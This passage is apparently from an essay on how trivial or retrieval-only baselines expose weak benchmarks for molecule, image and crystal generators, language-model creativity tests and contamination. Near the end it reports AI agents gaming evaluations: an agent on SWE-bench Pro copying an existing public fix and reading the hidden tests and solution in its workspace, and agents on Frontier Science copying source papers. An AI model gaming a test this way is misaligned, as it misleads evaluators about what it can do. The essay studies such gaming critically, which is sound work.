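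No system can reach a total score of 20, because a perfect score on the camphor and menthol task would require a molecule identical to both. A similar task combines two other drugs. The best scores on these two tasks were 0.438 and 0.432. If those are the highest possible, the maximum total is 18.87 and Graph GA's skill rises from 0.74 to 0.87.

The floor also depends on which molecules the database contains. Brown and colleagues removed molecules too similar to any of ten marketed drugs, including celecoxib. The best-of-dataset baseline therefore scored 0.505 on rediscovering celecoxib, instead of the 1.000 it would have scored with the drug left in.

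They also used the dummy to reject goals that were too easy. Several earlier papers had tested generators on how well they maximised QED, a formula for how drug-like a molecule is. Best of dataset scored 0.948 on this goal, and so did the LSTM and both genetic algorithms. A paper that reported only its own 0.948 would have seemed to show successful design, even though the database already contained molecules that scored as high.

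Even a high score above the floor may not mean that the molecules are useful. Brown and colleagues filtered the top 100 molecules for each goal to remove unstable or otherwise unsuitable structures. About 77% of the molecules passed for both best of dataset and the LSTM, but only 40% passed for Graph GA. The filters are controversial and incomplete, but given these results, the LSTM, which had the second-highest score, looks at least as good as Graph GA, which had the highest.

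Results also depend on how many molecules a program may score. *Test-Time Training Scaling Laws for Chemical Exploration in Drug Design* (2025) reran GuacaMol with a limit of 10,000. On six of the tasks, including both tasks that combine two drugs, SMILES GA scored below a baseline labelled "SCREEN", presumably a form of virtual screening. Graph GA and the LSTM scored above it.

Renz and colleagues tested whether programs that optimise a score find better molecules or just exploit the scorer. For each of three proteins that drugs act on, they split the known data in half and trained a classifier on one half to predict which molecules would be active. Graph GA, the LSTM and a third program then searched for molecules that this classifier rated highly. The researchers scored the results with two classifiers not used in the search, one trained on the same half of the data with a different random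 seed and one trained on the other half.

The target classifier's ratings rose faster than those of both controls. Ratings from the classifier trained on the other half of the data sometimes leveled off or fell while the target's kept rising. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from quirks of the target classifier and its training data. Nobody made the molecules, so the experiment cannot show how many would have worked.

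### Copying pictures of dogs

FCD is an adaptation of *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), the usual score for generated images. To calculate FID, researchers feed real and generated images into Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and record a list of numbers from inside the network for each image. They then compare the two sets of lists:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

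Here μ_r and μ_g are the lists of numbers averaged over the real and generated images. The covariance matrices Σ_r and Σ_g describe how those numbers vary, separately and together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and it is 0 if the averages and covariances match.

If the network gave only one number per image, the formula would reduce to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

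where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose images average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5 gets 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A program that returns training images at random will have an average close to 5 and a standard deviation close to 2, so its FID will be close to 0. The formula compares only the two collections as wholes, and nothing in it penalises a generated image for matching a training image.

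*On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes a competition that tested how contestants would respond to this. It ran on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and 924 teams took part. Each entry had to learn from 20,579 photographs of dogs and produce 10,000 new ones, with nine hours of computing and no internet access. The top five teams won $2,000 each.

The organisers expected copying, so they multiplied FID by a penalty, *m*. For each generated image, they found the most similar training image and measured the distance between the two images' feature vectors from the network. The average of these distances is *s*. If *s* was above a threshold, *m* was 1, leaving the FID unchanged. Below the threshold, *m* was about 1/*s*, so an entry with an FID of 4 and an *s* of 0.05 would score 80.

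Many contestants copied anyway. The organisers read the code of the 1,000 top-ranked entries and found that the copying ranged from submitting the training images to building networks to memorise them. One kind looked like an ordinary generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. But in these entries the discriminator learned only to recognise the training images, and the generator learned to reproduce each image from its own input code. The entries scored extremely well, and the organisers banned them after a long debate.

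Other contestants did with images what AddCarbon does with molecules. They passed training photographs through a network that compressed and rebuilt them, producing slightly altered copies that could avoid the penalty. A distance threshold catches such near-copies better than an exact-match test does, but someone has to choose the threshold. The organisers set theirs after entries had closed, let contestants appeal against wrongful penalties, and still had to inspect code by hand.

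Bai and colleagues also looked at 500 entries that had not cheated. Entries with better FIDs produced images closer to the training photographs, and the correlation between FID and that distance was above 0.95. They conclude that unintentional memorisation is a serious problem. The correlation alone doesn't establish that, because a realistic image of a dog should look more like some real dog than a blurry image does. Both measures also use the same network's numbers. They reply that the correlation stayed high among the top 100 entries, where people could barely see a difference in quality.

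A better test for copying would use real photographs that were not in the training set. If generated dogs are closer to the training images than these photographs are, the generator is probably copying. If they are about as close, their similarity to the training images does not suggest copying.

Bai and colleagues wanted every benchmark to require researchers to show generated images beside their nearest training images. FID, still a headline score, has no such requirement. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.54 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a generator that makes each image in one step. This score is no reason to suspect the generator of copying training images, but it cannot rule copying out.

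A copier would also do well on the ImageNet test in *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* by Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026). They weight some training images more than others and measure how closely their generator's output matches the weighted collection. Drawing training images at random with the same weights would give a nearly perfect match. The measure suits their goal of reproducing a chosen distribution, but it cannot show that the generated images are new.

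### New crystals from old ones

Researchers who generate crystals can use a stricter quality check. They estimate a crystal's energy with a quantum-mechanical simulation and count the crystal as stable if no combination of competing compounds made of the same elements has a lower energy. A crystal can resemble the training data and still fail this check.

*Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compares four AI generators with two older methods that cannot produce new structure types. *Random enumeration* takes one of 1,783 known structure types, fills it with randomly chosen elements and keeps the result if the electric charges can balance. *Ion exchange* starts with a known stable crystal and replaces one or more of its elements with chemically similar ones, so CaTiO₃ might become SrTiO₃.

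They collected 500 novel crystals from each method, counting a crystal as novel if it was not in a database of about 153,000 known compounds. The third column of figures below is the product of the first two.

| Method | Novel, of all outputs | Stable, of novel outputs | Novel and stable, of all outputs | New structure type, of novel outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | 72.4% | 9.2% | 6.7% | 0% |
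| MatterGen | 91.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| CrystaLLM | 98.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| CDVAE | 96.0% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 8.2% |
| Random enumeration | 98.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
| FTCP | 38.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Ion exchange produced stable new crystals in 6.7% of all outputs, compared with 2.8% for MatterGen, the best of the AI generators. Like AddCarbon, it makes a small change to a known item, but it chooses replacements using patterns learned from real crystals, so it is closer to a simple trained baseline than to a dummy. A stable new compound may be useful however it was found, but ion exchange's success means that finding one is not, by itself, evidence that a program can invent structures.

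Random enumeration is the more trivial baseline, and some of the generators barely beat it. CrystaLLM, a language model, got its chemical formulas from random enumeration and generated only the arrangement of atoms. It produced 12 stable crystals in 500 and random enumeration produced 7, a difference that could be due to chance.

The generators' clear advantage is in new structure types. They produced 91 crystals with structures that matched no known type, but none was stable. Szymanski and Bartel see this as a gap that future generators need to close. But if these crystals had been as likely to be stable as the generators' other novel outputs, only about two would have been stable, so finding none would not be surprising.

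An extra filtering step also changes the ranking. When Szymanski and Bartel used a fast machine-learning model to discard crystals it predicted to be unstable, the stability rate rose to 15.2% for ion exchange, 17.0% for CrystaLLM and 22.4% for FTCP. Random enumeration reached 7.6%. A paper that applied such a filter only to its own generator could attribute gains to the generator that came from the filter.

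Generative models can do better than trivial baselines when the goal is a particular property, such as an electronic band gap. Of FTCP's novel crystals, 61.4% had a band gap close to the requested value, compared with 37.2% for ion exchange and 11.2% for random enumeration. But only 3.0% of FTCP's crystals were stable, compared with 15.2% for ion exchange.

*LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark for crystal generators that includes several of these checks. It evaluates 12 generators and includes random enumeration and ion exchange as baselines. Its main measure counts only crystals that are stable, unique and novel. Novelty is checked against about 5 million structures, because a smaller database can make a generator's output look much newer than it is. Generators that produced more stable crystals tended to produce less novel and less varied ones.

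## Creativity tests for language models

Psychologists usually count an idea as creative if it is new and suits the task. Researchers often give language models creativity tests that psychologists designed for people. Some of these tests reward newness without checking whether an answer suits the task, so a random agent could do well on them. Others have known good answers that a retrieval-only agent could look up.

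### Ten unrelated words

In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which the psychologist Jay Olson and colleagues introduced in 2021, people name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program keeps the first seven valid nouns and looks up a vector for each. The score is 100 times the average distance between them:

DAT = 100 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over all i ≠ j

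Suppose someone names only "cat", "dog" and "volcano", and the cosine is 0.8 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.1 for the other two pairs. The distances are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the score is 67. Replacing "dog" with an unrelated noun that has a cosine of 0.1 with each of the other two words would raise the score to 90.

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 89.1 on this test, higher than 96% of 8,572 people. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* reports that language models beat the average person on the test but score far below highly creative people. Chen and Ding also drew nouns at random from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and these random lists beat most of the people and most of the models.

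Some of that success comes from rare words. The DAT normally uses GloVe word vectors, which can place a rare word too far from other words because GloVe was trained on few examples of it. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) replaced GloVe with SBERT, a network whose vectors depend less on how common a word is. They compared 15 models with 500 random lists, and no model beat the random average at any temperature. The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025.

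The random lists had one unfair advantage. The instructions forbid technical terms, but the scoring program checks only that each word is a common noun, so a random list can include obscure technical words that a model following the instructions would avoid. Random lists drawn only from everyday nouns would be a fairer baseline.

Nakajima and colleagues also told the models to maximise their DAT score, and most scored higher than with the usual instructions. They count this as another baseline without creative ability. But the same models still have to find the distant words, so this baseline isn't guaranteed to lack that ability. The result shows only that the wording of the prompt affects the score.

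An agent that gives the same list every time can also score well. In *Assessing the Creativity of Large Language Models*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) found that a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, came close to doing this. It used only 13 different words in 40 replies, with "basket" in every one, and averaged 84.0, compared with the human average of 78.4.

They also wrote a simple program to find better lists. It starts with a random noun and repeatedly adds the noun that is least similar, on average, to those already in the list. Its lists averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for 55 language models. The comparison with people is rough, because the human average uses GloVe alone and the other two figures average three sets of vectors. The program's lists all scored about the same, so a null agent that always submitted one of them would score about 94.

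The DAT may still be a good test for people. People find words by association, so "cat" brings "dog" to mind, and they must get away from such associations to score well. A program that draws words from a dictionary doesn't have this difficulty. The evidence that the DAT measures creativity in people is modest, though. DAT scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the Alternative Uses Task, which correlate at only about 0.2 with self-reported creative achievement.

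### Adding a cue

Nakajima and colleagues propose a Conditional DAT (CDAT), in which the ten words must also relate to a cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "harmony", "coalition" and "fragmentation". To qualify, a model's words must be significantly closer to the cues, on average, than random nouns are, so random nouns fail by definition. All 15 models passed, and their ranking then depended only on how far apart their words were. The smaller, cheaper models generally ranked higher.

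The check is so lenient that an agent should pass it by answering each cue with one related word and six random nouns. At the standard temperature, even the model closest to the random lists was 2.46 standard deviations above them in relatedness. If each of that model's seven words contributed equally, one related word would put the agent about 0.35 standard deviations above the random lists. With roughly 500 lists in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.06. The agent would therefore be more than five standard errors above chance, while the check requires about 3.3.

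Its words would also be nearly as far apart as random ones, so it would probably rank first. This is untested, because Nakajima and colleagues did not run such an agent. They recommend reporting relatedness alongside the main score, which would expose such an agent.

### Uses for a fork

The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. People may rate the answers, or a program may measure how far each answer is in meaning from the object.

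Psychologists have used this task since the 1960s, so there are many recorded answers. A retrieval-only agent could look up the top-rated answer for "brick" in a collection of human answers and match the most creative person in it. Chen and Ding warn that language models may have seen recorded uses in their training data, but they did not build such an agent. Choosing an object new to the test would make retrieval harder, though the agent could still return uses for a similar object.

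If a program scores answers by distance, a random noun works again. "Quasar" is far from "brick", although it isn't a use for one.

Distance scores can also depend on the length of the answer. Suppose the program represents an answer by the average of its word vectors. Suppose too that any two unrelated words have a cosine of *a*, because all the vectors share a small common component. Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each word and keeps the common component. The cosine between the object and an answer of *k* unrelated words is then

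a / √(a + (1 − a)/k)

With *a* = 0.1, this is 0.10 for one word, 0.19 for five and 0.23 for ten. The distance score falls from 90 to 81 to 77, although no individual word in the longer answers is closer to the object. A short answer would therefore score higher than a full explanation even if it were no more creative. Other ways of combining vectors could have a different effect.

Language models can also judge creativity. In *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses*, Wong, Goes and colleagues had four open models suggest uses for six objects, sometimes after reading a short note on a random dictionary word. One note described the virginal, an early keyboard instrument, and a model suggested using a fork to pluck its strings. With random notes, the average creativity rating rose from 69.6 to 88.1 out of 100.

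Randomness may not explain this rise, because notes about the object itself raised the rating almost as much, to 85.9. The judges seem to have rewarded almost any added detail. The judges were also the same four models that wrote the answers, and no person rated any of the answers. Wong and colleagues did not run a trivial agent that fills in a template, such as "use the fork to clean a [random noun]".

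### One word for three cues

In the Remote Associates Test (RAT), which dates from 1962, the test-taker sees three words and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese".

A program could solve this by looking up how often each candidate word forms a phrase with each cue, then choosing the candidate whose rarest phrase is the most common. "Chocolate" goes with "swiss" and "cake" but not with "cottage", so the program would choose "cheese". This method is much like the co-occurrence solver that Clark and colleagues used to filter school science questions. The program would do badly on items where the right phrase is rare or a wrong word also fits all three cues.

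Schapiro and colleagues gave 30 of these items to language models but did not report a score for a lookup program. The models scored between 0% and 96.7%. The test is supposed to measure how easily people make remote associations, but a table of phrases already contains all of them. A model's high score could therefore reflect memorized phrases.

### Text that nobody has written before

The *Creativity Index* measures how much of a text someone could rebuild from snippets on the web. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, compare each text with a collection of 900 million web documents. For a minimum length *L*, a text's *L-uniqueness* is the share of its words that are not part of any sequence of *L* or more words found in the collection. The index adds up these shares:

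Creativity Index = Σ uniq(L), summed over a range of L

If the first eight words of a 20-word text appear together on a web page, and no other sequence of five or more words matches anything, the text's uniqueness is 12/20 = 0.6 for *L* from 5 to 8, and 1 for any larger *L*. The values for *L* = 5, 6 and 7 add up to 1.8.

A retrieval-only agent that copies from the collection scores zero because all of its words match. Hemingway's writing would also score zero under this rule, so for older human texts Lu and colleagues removed every document that copied, quoted or cited the text.

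Random words, however, get the highest possible score. A vocabulary of 40,000 words allows about 10²³ five-word sequences. If the web documents average 1,000 words, they contain at most about 10¹² five-word sequences, so a random sequence will almost never match one. This result follows from the definition of the score, so there is no need to run the baseline.

An agent could also copy a web page and replace every fifth word. No sequence of five words would then match exactly, so the page would look completely new, as AddCarbon's molecules do. Lu and colleagues have a looser form of matching that includes close paraphrases and should catch many such copies, but their first comparison of people and models used only exact matches.

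On average, professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher than the language models. Training models on human preferences lowered their scores by 30.1%. Neither group wrote random words, so the gap is good evidence that these models, from around 2023, relied more on familiar phrases than the people did. It is much weaker evidence about whose ideas were more original.

### Research ideas that already exist

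An old idea in new words would score well on the Creativity Index and can fool a reader who doesn't know the source. A retrieval-only agent could present a published paper's method as its own proposal.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for copying in research proposals written by language models. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel such proposals were, but Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to search for similar existing work. The experts judged that 24% of 50 proposals either paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one, and they checked these cases with the papers' authors. Automatic plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch these cases.

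The sample is small, and experts who look for similarities will find more of them. A comparable figure for human proposals would help, since people also reinvent old methods. But the study gives good reason to distrust novelty ratings from judges who have not searched the literature.

### Do the measures agree?

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several automatic measures on pairs of sets, one labelled creative and the other uncreative. The table gives the creative set's average first. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and some researchers treat a high value as a sign of creativity.

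| Creative set / uncreative set | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by people / by language models | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.0 / 7.4 | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Unusual / ordinary solutions to practical problems | 0.76 / 0.75 | 14.0 / 14.1 | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Accepted / rejected research papers | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.6 / 8.5 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

The Creativity Index clearly separates only the stories, and perplexity separates nothing. The judge does better, but its ratings were consistent only 40% of the time when it rated the same item three times. This version of the Creativity Index averages the uniqueness values instead of adding them, so its maximum is 1 and a string of random words would score higher than every set in the table.

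The score also depends on the range of *L*. The 20-word text above averages 0.60 for *L* from 5 to 7 and 0.77 for *L* from 5 to 11. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* reports that changing the range in this way can alter the gap between two texts' scores by a factor of two.

Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. "Creative" means "written by a person" in the first row and "accepted by a conference" in the last, and both are only proxies for creativity. When annotators compared 30 pairs from each domain, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time. The index might do well on stories because it detects machine-written text, a use its inventors also recommend.

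*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models eight tasks and grouped the measures under quality, novelty and diversity. Novelty scores often correlated weakly or negatively with the others. Hou and colleagues include quality because random words would otherwise look very creative. But their overall score is the plain average of the three, so an agent that scored 0 for quality and 1 for both novelty and diversity would get 0.67. They offer the overall score only as a convenience and suggest that researchers choose among the separate scores.

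### Which tests predict creative work

Schapiro and colleagues asked whether models that do well on these tests also do well on larger creative benchmarks. They calculated each correlation twice, the second time after removing the part of the benchmark score that a general test of knowledge and reasoning could predict. If a correlation disappears the second time, the creativity test probably measures general ability. The table shows both correlations for three of the benchmarks, taken from the later of the study's two versions.

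| Test | Story writing (35 models) | Variety of replies (27 models) | Research ideas (28 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.76, then 0.53 | 0.06, then 0.08 | 0.23, then 0.20 |
| CDAT | 0.04, then 0.01 | 0.25, then 0.25 | 0.05, then −0.04 |
| RAT | 0.44, then 0.08 | −0.02, then −0.01 | 0.23, then 0.07 |

Only the DAT's two correlations with story writing and the RAT's first one are statistically significant. The DAT is the best predictor of story writing here, even though random nouns can beat it. The CDAT, which Nakajima and colleagues designed to fix the DAT, predicts none of the three. The RAT mostly tracks general ability.

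The earlier version, from May 2026, called the CDAT the best predictor of varied replies, with a correlation of 0.63 on the same benchmark. That correlation was not statistically significant, and it fell to 0.25 in the later analysis.

The May version also introduced the Divergent Remote Association Test (DRAT), which combines the DAT and the RAT. A model gets several unrelated anchor words, such as "heartbeat", "oscillator", "pipeline" and "topology". It must list ten nouns that differ as much as possible but could each apply metaphorically to all the anchors. The scoring has three steps:

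1. Measure each noun's similarity to its closest anchor.
2. Keep the noun only if it is closer than 90% of random nouns are.
3. Calculate the DAT score of the nouns that remain, or give zero if too few do.

A list with "river", "symphony" and "skeleton" scored 82.0. A list of near-synonyms such as "rhythm", "pulse" and "flow" scored 71.3, and a list of unrelated words, including "sunrise" and "quasar", scored 0.

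Random nouns do badly on this test. Each has a 10% chance of passing step 2, so on average only one word in a list of ten passes, and only 26% of lists have the two or more passing words needed to measure a distance. The agent that adds one related word to six random ones also does badly, because the test checks each word separately.

Judging by the scoring rule rather than an experiment, a lookup program might still do well. The nouns are supposed to fit all the anchors, but step 1 uses only the closest anchor. A program could list every noun that passes step 2 and then pick the ones farthest apart, without finding any metaphors.

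In the May version, the DRAT was the only test that significantly predicted scores for research ideas, with a correlation of 0.57, or 0.50 after removing general ability. Because the study covered about 21 models, the 95% interval around 0.57 is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Schapiro and colleagues also chose the closest-anchor rule because it performed better than the alternatives they tried, which favours the DRAT just as reporting the best of many prompts favours a model. Language models, not scientists, judged the research ideas. The later version of the study leaves out the DRAT, so the test's advantage still needs to be confirmed on new models.

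### Ranking models that are not gaming the test

A test that a trivial agent can beat may still rank other systems correctly. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, makes this case for the Torrance Tests, another set of creativity tests for people. GPT-4 arguably beats people on them, which casts doubt on using them to compare models with people, but the essay suggests they may still be useful for comparing models with each other.

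The DAT's correlation of 0.76 with story writing supports this defence. None of the models in that comparison drew nouns from a dictionary, so the success of random nouns does not explain why the better writers scored higher. Comparing models over time could be useful for the same reason. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested 14 models on the DAT and the Alternative Uses Task and found no evidence that models had become more creative.

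The defence holds only if nobody optimises for the test, which is hard to guarantee once developers care about the scores. The defence also does not support claims that a model is more creative than 96% of people, because people and models may reach their scores in different ways.

Even without deliberate gaming, a model may reuse a few words that score well. GPT-5.4 ranked first of 55 models on the DAT, but it used "quasar" in 39 of 40 replies and only 98 different words across them. Command R+, which ranked 14th, used 351 different words. In five pairs of models, additional training to follow instructions raised the average DAT score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words from 296 to 97.

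The DAT doesn't detect this repetition because it scores each reply separately. The essay recommends scoring many outputs together. Counting the different words in 40 replies would expose an agent that always gives the same ten words, but random nouns would again get the highest score.

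## Language models that may be recalling the answer

Tatarchenko and colleagues could look up the nearest training chair because they had the full set. Outside researchers cannot do this for most language models because developers seldom publish their training data. A model that works as an agent may also be able to search the web, whose contents change every day. Researchers cannot run a retrieval-only agent without a known collection to search, so they need substitutes.

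### What a model might remember

Suppose a test asks how many ways there are to cover a strip 2 squares wide and 10 squares long with dominoes. The answer is 89. A model could reach it by remembering any of these:

- *The answer.* The model has seen this question, followed by "89".
- *A worked solution to a near-identical problem.* The model has seen the count for a strip 12 squares long and repeats the steps with 10.
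- *A general technique.* The model knows that one can often count large cases by building them from smaller ones. It works out that the strip must end in one upright domino or two flat ones, so the count for length 10 is the count for 9 plus the count for 8.

A model that remembered the answer can't be said to have reasoned its way to 89. Knowing the technique would count only against a claim that the model invented it, not against a claim that it reasoned. People also learn techniques from textbooks, and they still have to work out which one fits and how to apply it.

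Recalling a worked solution is fine if the claim is that the model can solve domino-counting problems, but it is a shortcut if the claim is that the model can handle problems unlike any it has seen. It is also hard to separate worked solutions from techniques, since people often learn a technique by seeing enough worked solutions.

### A training set that anyone can search

Olmo 3 is one of the few language models with public training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data for *semantic duplicates* of test questions. A training item is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, even if the wording is quite different. A language model judged whether the training items with vectors most similar to those of the test questions were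 duplicates.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest matches. So did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and the true figure is probably higher because the search covered only 1% of the general pretraining data. But only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so an agent that returned the nearest item would usually not return a duplicate.

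The 100% figure for MBPP is less damaging than it sounds. One exercise is to flatten a nested list, which any programming course might cover, and a student who had practised it would still get credit in an exam. The CodeForces figure is more worrying because competition problems are supposed to need thought, although the easier ones were more likely to have duplicates.

Developers usually filter test questions out of their training data by looking for matching strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' filters to the duplicates they had found, and together the filters removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones. Filters can also miss exact copies. One of Olmo's training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

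The researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, so the model had learned something about MuSR questions in general rather than just recalling answers. Scores on a related detective benchmark did not rise, but this is a weak comparison because Olmo scored only 28% on it, close to the 24% expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers used in training, so some of the gain on MuSR may have come from imitating a stronger model.

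Scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate. But they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR itself, so the experiment does not show that duplicates had inflated Olmo's own MuSR score.

A model can learn a benchmark's style without seeing leaked questions. *RECIPE-MATCHING, NOT EQUIVALENCE* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) studies search models that must find a reworded copy of a mathematics problem. A language model wrote the benchmark's reworded copies using a published prompt. A search model trained on other problems reworded with that prompt scored 62% on the easy level, while one trained on rewordings made by algebra software scored 17%. Leaked test items explained only about 1 point of this 45-point difference. On real duplicates, taken from olympiad problems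 printed in two languages, both trained models did worse than the same model without the extra training.

### Changing the problem

Researchers who cannot search the training data can change the test. If a model has memorised the answer "89", asking about a strip of length 11 should reveal this. Different changes detect different kinds of memorisation, as this idealised table shows.

| How the solver gets its answer | New numbers | New wording | Old method no longer works |
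|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the answer to this exact text | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Recognises the problem and remembers the answer | wrong | right | wrong |
| Repeats a remembered worked solution | right | right | wrong |
| Works it out | right | right | right |

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the first two changes on school mathematics problems in several languages. It first had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solve the original and both altered versions to check that new numbers changed the answer, that new wording kept it, and that the problems still made sense. A badly altered problem would lower scores even for a model that had memorised nothing.

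Changing the names and numbers in a problem makes little difference to the accuracy of at least one recent model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which alters the names and numbers in grade-school math problems. When the model reasoned step by step in words, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, and 1.8% of problems "broke" when altered. Remembered answers therefore cannot explain much of its score on the original problems, though remembered worked solutions could, because the same steps work with the new numbers. The altered problems may also have been in the training data, as GSM-Symbolic has been public since 2024.

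Detecting a remembered method requires a bigger change to the problem. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage, so he needs seven crossings. If the boat can hold all three, he needs only one. A model that still describes seven crossings is almost certainly repeating the old solution.

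*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tests models on 25 famous logic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different details and solutions. Eleven leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. They often gave the old solution or an explanation that no longer fitted. Those errors are better evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy, since an altered puzzle may be harder. Newer models may do better.

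*MatheMagic* (2025) generates new arithmetic tests with altered rules. If "+" meant multiplication, 3 + 4 would be 12, and a model that had memorised "3 + 4 = 7" would get it wrong. The benchmark has nine such changes and five test sets of 405 examples each. Changes that required several steps of reasoning were far harder for models than a simple swap of operations, and models trained on examples overfitted to the patterns they had seen. A high score is good evidence against recall, but a low score is harder to interpret because a person who can reason well may also write 7 out of habit.

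A model can have memorized the answer to a newly written problem if the problem reuses a well-known mistake. In *Aligning Autoresearch* by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), an AI agent built a benchmark of faulty machine-learning code for other models to repair. A language model reviewing the tasks flagged two as classic mistakes with public explanations, "likely memorized" by the solvers. One was forgetting to clear the gradients between training steps.

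Another test gives the model only the start of a question. If a problem stops at "Priya buys 14 notebooks and", nobody can work out the answer, so a model that supplies the missing numbers or the right total has probably seen the problem before. Balepur and colleagues used the same idea when they left answer choices blank. Problems published after the model's training ended are a useful control, because the model should fail to complete them. But a model that cannot complete the text may still remember the method, and Spiesberger and colleagues note that tests based on matching text are unlikely to detect semantic duplicates.

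### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent that searches for an answer leaves a record of what it opened and copied, so researchers can sometimes see it retrieve the answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, a study from July 2026, examined 2,385 such records from 15 benchmarks.

In one record from SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair or extend real software, the task was to let Open Library, an online book catalogue, import entries from ISBNdb, a book database. Open Library's developers had already made this change in its public code. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, downloaded that code, searched its history for the change, and copied the finished files into its answer. On another task, the agent's workspace contained the correct solution and the hidden tests. The agent read both and confirmed that its files matched the solution exactly.

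SWE-bench Pro is supposed to measure whether an agent can write a code change itself. This agent found an existing fix and used it, as a working programmer would be right to do, so its score is not evidence that it could have written the fix. Blocking access to the public code during the test would separate the ability to write a fix from the ability to find one.

The study found problems of this kind in 14 of 130 SWE-bench Pro records and 23 of 106 SWE-bench Verified records. The researchers already suspected all the records examined, so these rates don't measure how common copying is on the benchmarks as a whole.

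On Frontier Science, a set of research tasks, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 made 960 attempts and passed 494. The study assessed all 494 passes and judged that 331 (67%) overstated the agent's ability, mostly because it had found the paper behind the task and copied the solution. Removing those passes would cut the success rate from 51% to 17%. The lower figure is probably too low, as some of the 331 attempts might have succeeded without the paper. On the other hand, the automatic judge missed 9 of 38 cases of copying in a sample that people had checked.

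Attempts that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, and the others averaged 0.403. The study attributes a gap of 0.447 to access to the answer, citing a comparison on the same tasks without the source. But 0.447 is also the difference between the two averages. If the gap was calculated from them, some of it could come from other differences between the attempts, such as which tasks they involved.

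The records are much less helpful when a model answers from memory. One task was to produce a *sorting network* (a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 16 numbers in order) with as few comparisons as possible. The agent wrote out a published 60-comparison network and got full marks, and its record contained no sign of a search for one. In the hand-checked Frontier Science sample, three answers came from memory without tools, and the study treated them as outside its scope.

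### "Open" Erdős problems

Testing models on unsolved problems can rule out recall only if someone knows the problems are unsolved. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at Manchester, began listing them on a website in 2023 and marking each one open or solved.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified solutions to 10 Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on 11 more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", but later deleted the post. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved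 the problems. According to The Decoder, "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

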